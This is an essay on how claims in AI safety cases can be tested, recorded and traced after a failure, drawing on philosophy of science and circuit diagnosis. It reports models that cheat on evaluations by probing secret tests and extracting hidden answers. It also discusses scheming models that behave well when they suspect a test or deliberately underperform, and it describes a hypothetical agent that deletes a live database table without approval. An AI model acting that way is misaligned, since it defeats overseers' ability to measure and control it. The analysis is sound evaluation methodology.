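A test can refute a claim of completeness by revealing a missing item, such as moonrise at Thule. It can't confirm one, because testers can only test for what they have thought of. Proof has the same weakness. *The Moonrise Problem* quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who asked whether proving the Thule software correct would have prevented the alarm. It would not have, because it would only have shown that the program matched its specification, and engineers who forget the moon when writing a program will also forget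 it when writing the specification. The essay also argues that a warning system could in principle cope with surprises its designers had never listed, if it had learned a good enough model of the world. This would replace the claim that the list is complete with a claim that the model predicts well in unfamiliar conditions, which is also hard to test.

Reviewers can at least estimate how much a list leaves out. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals are in both, and the same arithmetic works for hazards. Suppose two teams independently look for routes to an unauthorised change. One finds 20 and the other 15, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate assumes that every route is equally easy to find, and it leaves out hazards that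 neither team could have imagined, such as the moon at Thule.

### Claims about the future

Nobody can test in January what an agent will be able to do in April, but the company can test it in April, when C7 becomes an ordinary claim about ability. Monthly tests would turn one claim about six months into six claims about what the agent can do at the time of each test, plus the assumption that nothing important changes between tests.

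A good track record helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini worked out that if we start from ignorance and a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, its expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer who has made the same forecast about five earlier models and been right each time, this is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the new model is like the old ones, which is often disputed.

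### Definitions and thresholds

No test can determine how reliably a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Whoever writes the safety case has to choose this threshold, just as a company or regulator has to choose how much risk to accept.

Analysis can show what a threshold would mean in practice. Littlewood and Strigini translate the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours into a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in 30 years. A reader can judge more easily whether that probability is tolerable than whether the original rate is. But the judgement is still a choice, and it can change over time. The reactor protection system at Sizewell B in England had to have a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on to act. Twenty years later, the requirement for a proposed new British reactor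 was a hundred times stricter.

An incident can therefore make a threshold look badly chosen without showing that anyone got a fact wrong. When investigators find that the problem is a definition, they should say so and refer it to whoever has the authority to set that definition.

### The assumptions beneath AI evaluations

AI developers rely heavily on the classes of claim that are hardest to test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what a developer must assume before it can treat a model's poor results on tests of dangerous abilities as evidence of safety. Three of the assumptions are about existing models and correspond roughly to C1, C2 and C3: the evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are a valid measure of the dangerous task, and testing has brought out the model's full abilities.

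Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can consult experts and get better access to the model than an attacker would. They are much more doubtful when the danger comes from the system acting by itself. It may notice opportunities that people overlook, succeed by methods that the proxy tasks don't require, or deliberately do badly on the tests. Evaluators would also have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they would have to find the limit of what the model can do.

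Forecasting the next model takes seven more assumptions. The first is that evaluators have foreseen the threats it will bring. Evaluators usually watch for precursor abilities, which are simpler and expected to appear before the dangerous ones. This assumes that the precursors are prerequisites for the dangerous abilities, that the proxy tasks measure them, and that testing brings them out fully. It also assumes a long enough gap between the two for a test to take place after the precursor appears and before the dangerous ability does. Finally, evaluators must be able to track everything that makes models more capable and use it to forecast accurately. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers report honestly. They see no way at present to rigorously justify the assumption about prerequisites or the one about the gap, since a precursor and a dangerous ability might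 appear together.

Researchers have since examined some of these assumptions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check proxy tasks. Researchers would rate tasks on several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. This could show that a proxy predicts results on other safe tasks well, but going from safe tasks to the harmful one would still be an extrapolation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, and judges the warrant for the proxy tasks only moderately supported.

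*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines a related assumption about conduct. Many safety tests describe a situation to a bare language model and ask what it would do. Relying on the answers means assuming that an agent built on the model would act accordingly. In one example, a questionnaire tells the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself. A real agent would have to infer the planned replacement from emails, chat messages and files, and it would have tools to act with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find the assumption implausible, but they call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

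Barnett and Thiergart also asked developers to publish their assumptions and justify them. Progress looks uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75 per cent for justifying its elicitation methods but 10 per cent for stating the assumptions its assurance processes depend on. The developer had promised to explain its "overall reasoning" but gave no examples.

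### Whether high assurance is within reach

Some AI safety researchers conclude that companies will not succeed in making a high-assurance case against scheming if very capable systems arrive within a few years. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of catastrophe is a fraction of one per cent. A scheming model has a strong incentive to behave well when it suspects a test, so good behaviour is almost as probable from a schemer as from an honest model. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, and the risk estimate depends mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

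In an invented example, a company wants the risk below 1 in 400, and its best evidence leaves a 4 per cent chance that the model schemes. The second leg of its case, its control measures, must then fail against a scheming model less than 1 time in 16. The company has to justify that figure for measures that it may have built in a hurry and can test only on models that imitate a schemer. It would also need to show that a hostile government could not steal the model and run it without any controls.

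The argument is strong when applied to behavioural tests. It would weaken if researchers learned to read a model's aims reliably from its internal workings, because a model could no longer pass just by behaving well. The sceptics do not expect this to happen in time.

Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They still want evaluations to go ahead, because a model's success at a dangerous task is a warning that doesn't depend on those assumptions. Other researchers accept that high assurance is out of reach but oppose a pause by one careful company acting alone, because less careful rivals would carry on and the careful company would lose its chance to reduce the danger they create. These researchers would rather the company estimated the risk openly and spent its effort where that would lower the risk most.

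Older work on software offers some support for using partial evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. They recommended stating each claim with the confidence the evidence justifies, and saw it as a benefit of the method that this confidence sometimes turns out to be low.

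This makes partial evidence useful, but not sufficient for every decision. A company with 80 per cent confidence in its safety case might reasonably let the agent edit a test website but keep it away from a payment system. When a system can't meet the usual standard of proof, Littlewood and Strigini saw two honest alternatives to leaving it unused. One is to deploy it while admitting that confidence in it is limited. The other is to set a less stringent requirement, at least at first. They regarded the second as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise as a technical finding.

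## Agreeing on what was observed

A test result can refute a claim in a safety case only if people accept the result. Suppose a reviewer rescores the coding agent's 200 proxy tasks by hand. The company's records show that the model failed task 37, but the reviewer reads the same output and marks the task as solved. If the reviewer is right, C5 (the scoring was right) is false, and the company can no longer argue that the model solved nothing. Otherwise, the reviewer's record is wrong and the case is unaffected.

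Philosophers argued about this kind of problem between 1932 and 1934. Most of them belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to express all of science in one clear language and test it against experience. They used the term "protocol sentence" for a sentence that records an observation and is used to check a theory. They disagreed about whether a protocol sentence can be wrong and, if it can, how to decide whether to reject it.

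### Neurath and Carnap on fallible records

Rudolf Carnap at first treated protocol sentences as a foundation that needed no checking. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), the sociologist Otto Neurath replied that science has no such foundation. He compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock to start afresh.

Neurath wanted a complete protocol sentence to name the observer and the time. In his example, Otto writes at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 he perceived a table in the room. The whole sentence can be true even if a part inside it is false. Otto may have seen a bird and told himself so, but written "table" to amuse himself.

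Neurath also imagined a scholar called Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon records that he saw only a table in the room, and with his right hand that he saw only a bird. Scientists cannot accept both records, even if nobody can tell which to reject, and perhaps they should reject both. Neurath gave his own observations no special standing, and accepted that he might discard one of his protocols and adopt one of Kalon's.

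This makes it possible to correct a record, and an investigator can use the names and times to work out whom to ask about what. But Neurath gave no rule for choosing what to correct. He pictured a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever a new protocol contradicts the accepted sentences. Someone must then replace the protocol or rebuild the machine. The philosopher Karl Popper, who was not a member of the Circle, objected that if people may delete any protocol they find inconvenient, they can defend any theory.

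Carnap answered Neurath in *On Protocol Sentences* (written in 1932, translated in 1987). He thought they were describing two legitimate ways to build a scientific language. In one, protocols are raw signals outside the language. Carnap imagined a machine that displays numbered discs. Observers notice that discs 1 and 4 appear together in light rain, and discs 1 and 5 in heavy rain, so they compile a dictionary in which 1 means "it is raining", 4 means "lightly" and 5 means "hard". If the machine then shows 1, 4 and 5 together, the translation contradicts itself. The signals are only events and can't contradict each other, so the observers keep them and revise the dictionary.

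This arrangement preserves the raw record and works for any source, including a machine or a small child. However, all the doubt is then about the dictionary, which someone could rewrite after every inconvenient signal.

Carnap also noticed that observers can translate a signal cautiously or boldly. When a man says his word for rain, they may infer that it is raining, or only that he is in the state that rain usually produces in him. The cautious translation is more reliable, but people usually want to know what the bold one claims. Similarly, "the grading program returned 'fail'" is more reliable than "the model failed", but a reviewer learns less from it.

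In the other arrangement, protocols are ordinary sentences of science. Carnap preferred a version he had learned from Popper, in which any sentence about a particular event can serve as a protocol. His example was the pendulum law, T = 2π√(l/g), where T is the time of one full swing, l is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of 245.3 cm, the law gives 3.14 seconds. An experimenter times 20 swings at 63 seconds, or 3.15 seconds each, which is close enough to support the law.

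Anyone who doubts the timing can ask for evidence that the clock is accurate and that its hands stood where the experimenter said. A second observer can watch the clock, and a physiologist can confirm that the experimenter was not feverish or affected by a drug. Carnap held that this checking has no natural end. Scientists can therefore use their ordinary notes and check them only when someone has a doubt, but they have to decide for themselves when to stop.

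### Schlick and Popper on where checking stops

Moritz Schlick, the Vienna Circle's leader, thought his colleagues' account of knowledge had disconnected it from reality. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), he agreed that written protocols are fallible, since an observer may lie, a printer may make a mistake and memory may fail. But he argued that if scientists may give up any sentence and need only keep the rest consistent, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook.

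Schlick's remedy was the momentary affirmation, such as "here now blue". Nobody can understand these words without attending to the blue, so understanding the affirmation and checking it are the same act. He concluded that an affirmation can't be mistaken. But it lasts only as long as the experience. If Schlick writes down that M. S. saw blue on a certain day in April 1934, that record is a hypothesis, which others can doubt.

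Affirmations explain why observation should count for more than consistency. *Hidden Agendas Knowledge and Verification* recounts that Schlick insisted he could check what his guidebook said about a cathedral's spires by standing in front of the cathedral. But an affirmation is no use to anyone who was not there. An engineer who watches a model solve a task may have no doubt about it at the time, but a reviewer six months later has only the log. Carnap also objected, in a passage quoted by Max (2021), that testing a hypothesis requires deriving an observation from it, and he could not see how to derive a sentence containing "here" and "now".

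Schlick also made a more practical suggestion, that people should look at a record's origin to judge how open it is to correction, not at how much else they would have to change if they kept it. An investigator who follows this advice asks how the company and the reviewer each arrived at their score for task 37, and ignores which score would save the safety case.

Popper's own account used basic statements, which describe an observable event at a particular place and time. He held that even these go beyond what anyone observes. "Here is a glass of water" implies that the object will behave as glass and water do, and nobody can confirm all of that with a single look. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when describing it presupposes a theory. "The model cheated" is theory-laden because it presupposes a view of what the task allowed.

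Popper thought that anyone who tries to justify every statement must accept some statements as dogma, go on justifying forever, or appeal to the feeling of having perceived something. He found none of these attractive, but settled for a mild and temporary dogma. He thought investigators should stop at statements that are easy to test and that they can probably agree on, and continue testing if they don't agree. Anyone with the right training can then reopen the question of what was observed, and whether a theory stands depends on which statements investigators decide to accept.

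### The layers of a test record

"The model failed task 37" omits everything that happened between the model's answer and the entry in the log. Carnap doubted that Neurath's nested sentences were practical, but for a test record they make a useful checklist. In Neurath's manner, the record becomes:

According to a log entry made at 14:07, the model produced an output at 14:05, and the grading program marked it at 14:06 as not meeting the criterion for task 37.

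| Layer | How it can be wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry | It belongs to another model's run, or someone altered it. | Compare it with the stored transcript. |
| The grader's judgement | The grading program crashed, and the crash went into the log as a failure. | Score the output again by another method. |
| The output | A time limit cut the model off in the middle of its answer. | Read the transcript to the end. |
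| The criterion | It rejects correct answers, or accepts wrong ones. | Have experts solve the task, and grade their answers. |

Anyone who uses a test result against a safety case relies on all four layers. If one of them is wrong, correcting the record may remove the contradiction, and every claim about the model may still be true. Many philosophers hold more generally that observations test groups of statements together, and here the group includes the record. Even a perfect record shows only that one output failed one criterion, so the company's argument also requires C2 and C3.

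Errors in the criterion are the hardest to notice because rerunning the grading does not reveal them. A second run will probably expose a grading program that crashes at random, but a criterion that rejects a correct answer will reject it every time.

### Faulty criteria in two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to measure coding ability. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests its solution must pass. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported.

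The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected many programs that worked. For a large share of the problems, failing the tests was therefore poor evidence that the model could not write working code.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 known cases are about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The selection also made the audit one-sided, because tests that accept wrong solutions make problems easier to pass, and many such problems would have fallen outside the 138.

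Careful selection had not prevented these faults. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with bad tests. In 2026 the company recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its later audit of that benchmark found faults that could distort results in about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

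The research organisation Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. It released the corrected set, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), in June and said the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the originals. Errors in an answer key are hard to notice while models fail nearly every problem, because failure on a very hard problem is expected.

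Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a commercial blog post, reports that every model's score rose as a result, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore still mostly adequate for choosing between two models. A safety case, however, usually depends on the absolute score, because it claims that a model falls below some threshold. In both benchmarks, the reported faults mostly made models look less able than they were, which is the dangerous kind of error for an inability argument.

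### One set of runs, three time horizons

Sometimes people agree on what a model did but dispute how to score it. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

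| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise.

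In Carnap's terms, the transcripts are the signals and the scoring rule is the dictionary. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

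The right scoring rule depends on the claim that the test is meant to support. A customer who wants software written as instructed should count cheating as failure. The company with the coding agent wants to know whether its model can get round access controls, so it should count a run as a success if the model gets round one to extract a hidden answer. METR's usual rule produces the lowest estimate of ability, which makes it the least cautious choice for an inability argument. Counting cheating as success also has limits, since a model that extracts the answer to a long task has not shown that it can do the work.

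### Settling a disputed record

Testers can prevent many disagreements about what was observed by setting the scoring rules before they see any results. The rules should cover cheating, crashes, unfinished runs and partial solutions, and specify the claim each score is meant to support. Testers who write the rules afterwards already know which ones will give the answer they want.

Companies should keep complete transcripts, including the model's raw output, every command it ran and the version of the grading program. OpenAI has advised making transcripts tamper-proof. With these records, a reviewer who rejects the company's scoring rule can apply a different one to the same runs, as METR did.

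Two people should score each output without seeing the other's verdict. Suppose each of them gets 5 per cent of the 200 outputs wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 19 outputs, and a third person can read those. On average, they will agree on a wrong verdict for only one output in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). The method depends heavily on independence, because two scorers who apply the same faulty criterion will agree on wrong verdicts. Somebody else therefore has to check the criterion, preferably by solving the task.

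Finally, both sides need a rule for when to stop questioning a record. Popper suggested a good one for scientific disputes. Anyone who rejects a result should say what is true instead and how others can test it, because doubt alone is not enough. For the coding agent, a score might stand once two scorers have read the whole transcript and agreed, unless someone names a specific error and a way to check for it. Because overlooking a dangerous ability is worse than a false alarm, the company could act at once on any record of the agent succeeding and wait for the second scorer only when the record shows it failing.

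### Whether the decision is arbitrary

Popper called accepting a basic statement a free decision, which experience can prompt but cannot justify. If he is right, it is hard to see what stops a company from deciding that every record that conflicts with its safety case is a mistake.

Part of the answer is that people decide where to stop looking, but not what they find. The company can choose to accept the log entry for task 37 without opening the transcript, but if it does open the transcript, it cannot choose whether a command to read a protected file is there. Popper also allowed decisions only about particular events, and let those determine whether general claims are rejected. On his view, nobody may simply decide that the model lacks an ability, because that is a general claim.

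His favourite comparison was with trial by jury. As he described it, people can challenge a jury's verdict only by arguing that the jury broke the rules of procedure, so the verdict is only as trustworthy as the procedure. A company that writes the scoring rules, picks the scorers and hears the appeals has a poor procedure, so at least one scorer should come from outside the company.

Popper also seems wrong to deny that experience can justify a record. Two engineers who have read the command in the transcript have good reason to believe the model issued it, even though they could have misread it. Schlick was right that observation has an authority of its own. Investigators can still follow Popper's procedure without accepting his view of experience.

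METR's three figures are a hard test for the procedure because one decision, how to count cheating runs, changed the result so much. But anyone testing a definite claim can make that decision based on the claim. If the claim doesn't settle this, or too little evidence remains, investigators should be able to return no verdict, as METR in effect did.

Task 37 might turn out in the same way. Suppose the transcript shows that the model opened a protected file, copied the expected answer and submitted it. The grading program detected the copying and returned "fail", while the reviewer saw a correct answer and wrote "solved". Neither result came from misreading the output. But the company included task 37 to test whether the model could get around access controls, and the model did. The fault is in the criterion, and C5 is false even though the log is accurate and the grading program worked as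 designed.

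## Listing the claims that a failure could refute

Suppose nobody had questioned task 37 and the company deployed the coding agent with all seven claims in place. In the fourth month, the agent deletes a table from a live customer database without an engineer's approval. The company and its reviewers agree that this happened. T is therefore false, and an investigator has to list the suspect claims, meaning those whose falsehood could explain the failure.

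Since C1 to C7 together entail T, at least one of them is false:

not T, therefore (not C1) or (not C2) or … or (not C7)

The "or" allows several claims to be false at once. Seven claims that can each be true or false give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the incident excludes only the one in which all seven are true, leaving 127.

### A failed prediction in optics

To refute a proposition, a physicist uses it to predict an observation, then checks whether the prediction comes true. Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, objected that nobody can derive such a prediction from one proposition alone. The physicist also relies on many others that he takes for granted, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one proposition in the group is wrong. Scholars usually date the argument to 1906, when Duhem published the first edition of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*.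 Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, finds that Henri Poincaré's analysis of a then recent experiment in optics prompted Duhem to develop it.

One of Duhem's examples is an experiment on polarised light, in which the waves all vibrate in one direction. Franz Neumann held that this direction was parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam meeting its own reflection at a certain angle should produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the vibration's average kinetic energy, the energy of its motion. Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition fits the result if brightness depends instead on the average potential energy, which the medium stores as the vibration deforms it.

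Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker can instead take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. An investigator of a safety case does some of both. She can check C4 by itself by reading the records, but can test C2 (the tasks would reveal any listed ability) only by relying on other claims.

Since logic doesn't identify the false proposition, Duhem left the choice to what he called good sense. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the projectile theory with one correction after another, then gave it up. Duhem thought that Biot could have kept the theory without contradicting himself by changing some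 other assumption, but that this would have been unreasonable.

Good sense is a weak guide when people disagree. Duhem admitted that it is vague, that both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it, and that vanity makes a physicist too lenient towards his own theory. He also noticed that physicists of any period agree to leave some propositions untested and look for the error elsewhere. This is usually sensible, but they left the claim that light travels in straight lines untested for centuries before they gave it up. A company deciding which of its own claims to blame may have similar habits, and it has money at stake as well as pride.

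### Protecting a claim from refutation

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) from physics to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change enough of the others. Confirmation holism is the view that evidence confirms or refutes sets of statements, never one statement alone.

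This view has a weak and a strong version. The weak thesis is that no observation refutes a single claim, because observations always bear on groups of claims. The strong thesis is that people can keep any claim, whatever they observe, by changing other claims. Duhem argued for the weak thesis, so Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, calls it the Duhem thesis and separates it from Quine's. For safety cases, the weak thesis alone would make tracing a failure laborious, but if the strong thesis is also true, a company can protect any claim indefinitely.

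Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, attacked the strong thesis in the early 1960s. Take a hypothesis H and an observation O that seems to refute it. According to the strong thesis, some set of other assumptions, A, always exists such that H and A together entail O. If A can be anything, this is trivially true, because a defender of H can choose "if H, then O" as A, or quietly change the meaning of the words in H. If A has to be a substantial assumption, nobody has proved that a suitable one always exists, so the defender has to find one in each case and may fail.

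Grünbaum also argued that people can sometimes establish the other assumptions independently. His example was the geometry of a region of space. A surveyor whose measurements conflict with Euclid's geometry might suspect that her measuring rods have stretched or shrunk. But if rods made of different materials match in length wherever she carries them, she has good evidence that heat and similar influences are not distorting them, so the conflict counts against the geometry.

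Quine replied in a 1962 letter that he found Grünbaum's argument persuasive and that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. He later withdrew his suggestion about logic because he thought that anyone who revises logic is changing the subject. He also came to think that a prediction usually depends on a fairly modest chunk of theory, not the whole of science. Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, concluded that the dramatic versions of such theses are false and the true ones are harmless.

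Grünbaum's objection helps an investigator respond to excuses. Suppose the agent deleted the table by using a password it had found in a file, and the company wants to keep C1 (every route needs an ability on the list). The company could protect C1 for a while in two ways, but each would put another of its claims at risk. First, it could blame C6 and say that somebody had deployed a different version of the model. This is a substantial assumption, and an engineer can check it by comparing the two systems. Second, it could stretch the meaning of "getting round access controls", which is on the list, to cover using a password found in a file. C1 would then be safe, but C2 would be false, because the model would have a listed ability that none of the 200 tasks had revealed.

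### Support that reaches only some of the claims

Confirmation raises a similar problem. Einstein's general theory of relativity correctly explains a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. The statement "general relativity is true and the moon is made of cheese" also entails the shift, so a thorough holist would have to say that Mercury's orbit supports the whole statement, including the claim about the moon. Critics of this view, such as Grünbaum, accept that evidence can support many claims at once but deny that it always supports every part of a statement that entails it.

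A safety case can contain irrelevant conjuncts of this kind. Suppose an assessor has a confidence of 0.9 in C5 (the scoring was right) and 0.8 in C1, and regards them as independent. Her confidence that both are true is 0.72. A reviewer then rescores all 200 tasks by hand and finds no mistakes, which raises her confidence in C5 to almost 1 and in the pair to almost 0.8. The rescoring has supported the conjunction of C5 and C1, but her confidence in C1 is still 0.8, so further rescoring cannot raise her confidence in the pair above that.

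In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, the philosopher Florian Boge uses this limit to argue against scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories are probably true. Boge argues that the parts of a broad scientific theory can gain support only through the theory as a whole, and that some parts typically gain none. Our confidence in the theory then cannot exceed our initial confidence in those unsupported parts.

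Safety cases are better off than this, because reviewers can check several of the claims separately. But a claim like C1 comes close to Boge's description. A company may cite its 200 tests and months of trouble-free use as support for "the case", and a reader can easily assume that this support covers every claim. An investigator should ask what evidence there was for each claim.

### Conflict sets and smallest diagnoses

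Engineers who repair electronic circuits face the same problem as Duhem's physicist. In the 1980s, computer scientists turned part of the search for the fault into a procedure, which De Kleer and Williams (*Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, 1987) and Reiter (*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, 1987) developed independently.

Both papers discuss a small circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). With the example's inputs, each multiplier should produce 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should show 12. A2 does show 12, but A1 shows 10.

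If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, A1 would show 12. It shows 10, so at least one of the three is faulty. A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. The correct reading on A2 gives a second conflict set. If M1 and A1 are working, M2 must be producing 4, because 6 + 4 = 10. If M3 and A2 are working too, A2 should show 4 + 6 = 10. It shows 12, so M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working.

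A diagnosis has to account for both results, so it must include at least one part from every conflict set. It must also be smallest, in the sense that nobody could remove a part from it and still account for everything. The circuit has four such diagnoses:

- M1 is faulty;
- A1 is faulty;
- M2 and M3 are both faulty;
- M2 and A2 are both faulty.

M2 can't be the only faulty part, because its wrong output would have made the reading on A2 wrong as well. A pair of parts can be a smallest diagnosis even when some single parts are too, as long as neither member of the pair explains the failure alone. The parts that could each explain the failure alone are those that appear in every conflict set, which here are M1 and A1.

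More evidence doesn't always shorten the list. Reiter imagines an engineer measuring the output of M2 and getting 5. M2 must then be faulty, but A1's reading now also requires a fault in M1 or A1, and A2's requires one in M3 or A2. Four new diagnoses, each with three faulty parts, replace the four old ones.

The method can be used on arguments as well as circuits, because de Kleer and Williams count steps in a logical inference among the "constituents" it examines. They also distinguish two uses of the method. An engineer repairing a circuit assumes that the design is right and looks for a broken part, while a scientist revising a theory takes the world as given and looks for the mistake in the theory. The investigator of a safety case is in the scientist's position, because the agent may have worked exactly as its training made it work, and the mistake may lie only in what the company believed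 about it.

### Replaying the task

After the coding agent deletes the table, the only conflict set is C1 to C7. Any one of these claims being false could explain the incident, so there are seven smallest diagnoses, each containing one claim.

Suppose the company has kept a copy of the system that the testers examined, with the same model, prompts and tools and an empty memory. Engineers build a replica of the production systems and give the copy the job that the agent was doing when it deleted the table. They run the job 100 times and read every transcript by hand instead of using the scoring software. The copy never makes an unauthorised change.

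| If only this claim were false | What the replay should show |
|---|---|
| C1. The list of abilities covers every route | The change happens again, because the tested system can use the same unlisted route. |
| C2. The tasks would reveal any listed ability | The change happens again, because the tested system had the ability and the tasks missed it. |
| C3. The model tried | No change. The model holds back when it suspects a test, and it suspects one here. |
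| C4. The records show 0 of 200 | The change happens again, because the tested system had the ability and the author misread the records. |
| C5. The scoring was right | The change happens again, because the tested system had the ability and the software recorded its successes as failures. |
| C6. The deployed system is the tested one | No change. A different system deleted the table. |
| C7. Abilities will not grow | No change. The tested system lacks what the agent learned at work. |

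If C3, C6 and C7 were all true, the system in the replay would have the same abilities as the agent in the fourth month and would make the same effort, so it should delete the table too. It doesn't, so C3, C6 and C7 form a second conflict set. (This assumes that a model that tried on the 200 tasks would also behave normally in the replay.)

De Kleer and Williams describe how to update the list. Any old diagnosis that already contains a member of the new conflict set stays as it is, so C3, C6 and C7 remain. The investigator tries to extend each of the others by adding one member of the new set, so C1 becomes "C1 and C3", "C1 and C6" and "C1 and C7". But each of these pairs contains a claim that is already a diagnosis by itself, so the investigator crosses them out. The same happens to C2, C4 and C5, which leaves three of the original seven diagnoses.

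The replay is real progress, but it doesn't show that C1, C2, C4 and C5 are true. It shows only that errors in those claims can't explain the incident unless C3, C6 or C7 is also false. Of the 127 combinations that remained after the incident, it excludes the 15 in which C3, C6 and C7 are all true, leaving 112. The agent may well have learned something new at work (C7) while the list of abilities also had a gap (C1), and a company that deals only with the first problem would leave the second in place.

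Reiter's reason for looking at single faults first is that engineers normally expect parts to fail independently, so two faults at once are less likely than one. This reason is weaker for a safety case because its claims are rarely independent, and how much weaker depends on how likely the claims are to fail together.

A second leg also changes the list. Suppose the company had made a separate argument, resting on three further claims, that its monitoring software would block any unauthorised change. The incident then produces two conflict sets, one for each leg. If the legs have no claim in common, no single claim can explain the incident, and the smallest diagnoses are the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs with one claim from each leg. If both legs also rely on the company's inventory of production systems being complete, and the author has written this down as a claim, it is the only claim whose failure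 could explain the incident by itself.

### Chance as a further premise

The circuit method works best on equipment that behaves the same way every time. De Kleer and Williams assume that no part spontaneously changes its behaviour, which rules out intermittent faults. An AI agent usually violates this assumption because a language model's output is partly random. The same system may delete a table in one run and leave it alone in the next.

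Suppose the tested system would make the change in 1 run out of 20. The probability of 100 clean replays would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the engineers would almost certainly have seen the change. At 1 run in 1,000, that probability is about 90 per cent, so the clean replays provide almost no evidence. An agent that does 40,000 jobs in six months has many chances to do something rare.

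The investigator should therefore write down the premise that the replay relied on:

K. If the tested system could make this change, at least one of the 100 replays would have shown it.

The second conflict set is now C3, C6, C7 and K. The first is still C1 to C7, because the incident doesn't depend on K. C3, C6 and C7 each belong to both sets, so each remains a single suspect. There are now also four suspect pairs, made up of K with each of C1, C2, C4 and C5. Any of these four claims, which seemed to have dropped out, could still be the only false claim in the safety case if the clean replays were due to luck.

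### Premises that nobody wrote down

The method can trace a failure only to claims on the list. Reiter acknowledges that his theory has this limit, because it needs a list, fixed in advance, of the parts that might fail. He contrasts his theory with the work of Randall Davis, an AI researcher at MIT, on a fault that no such list would include.

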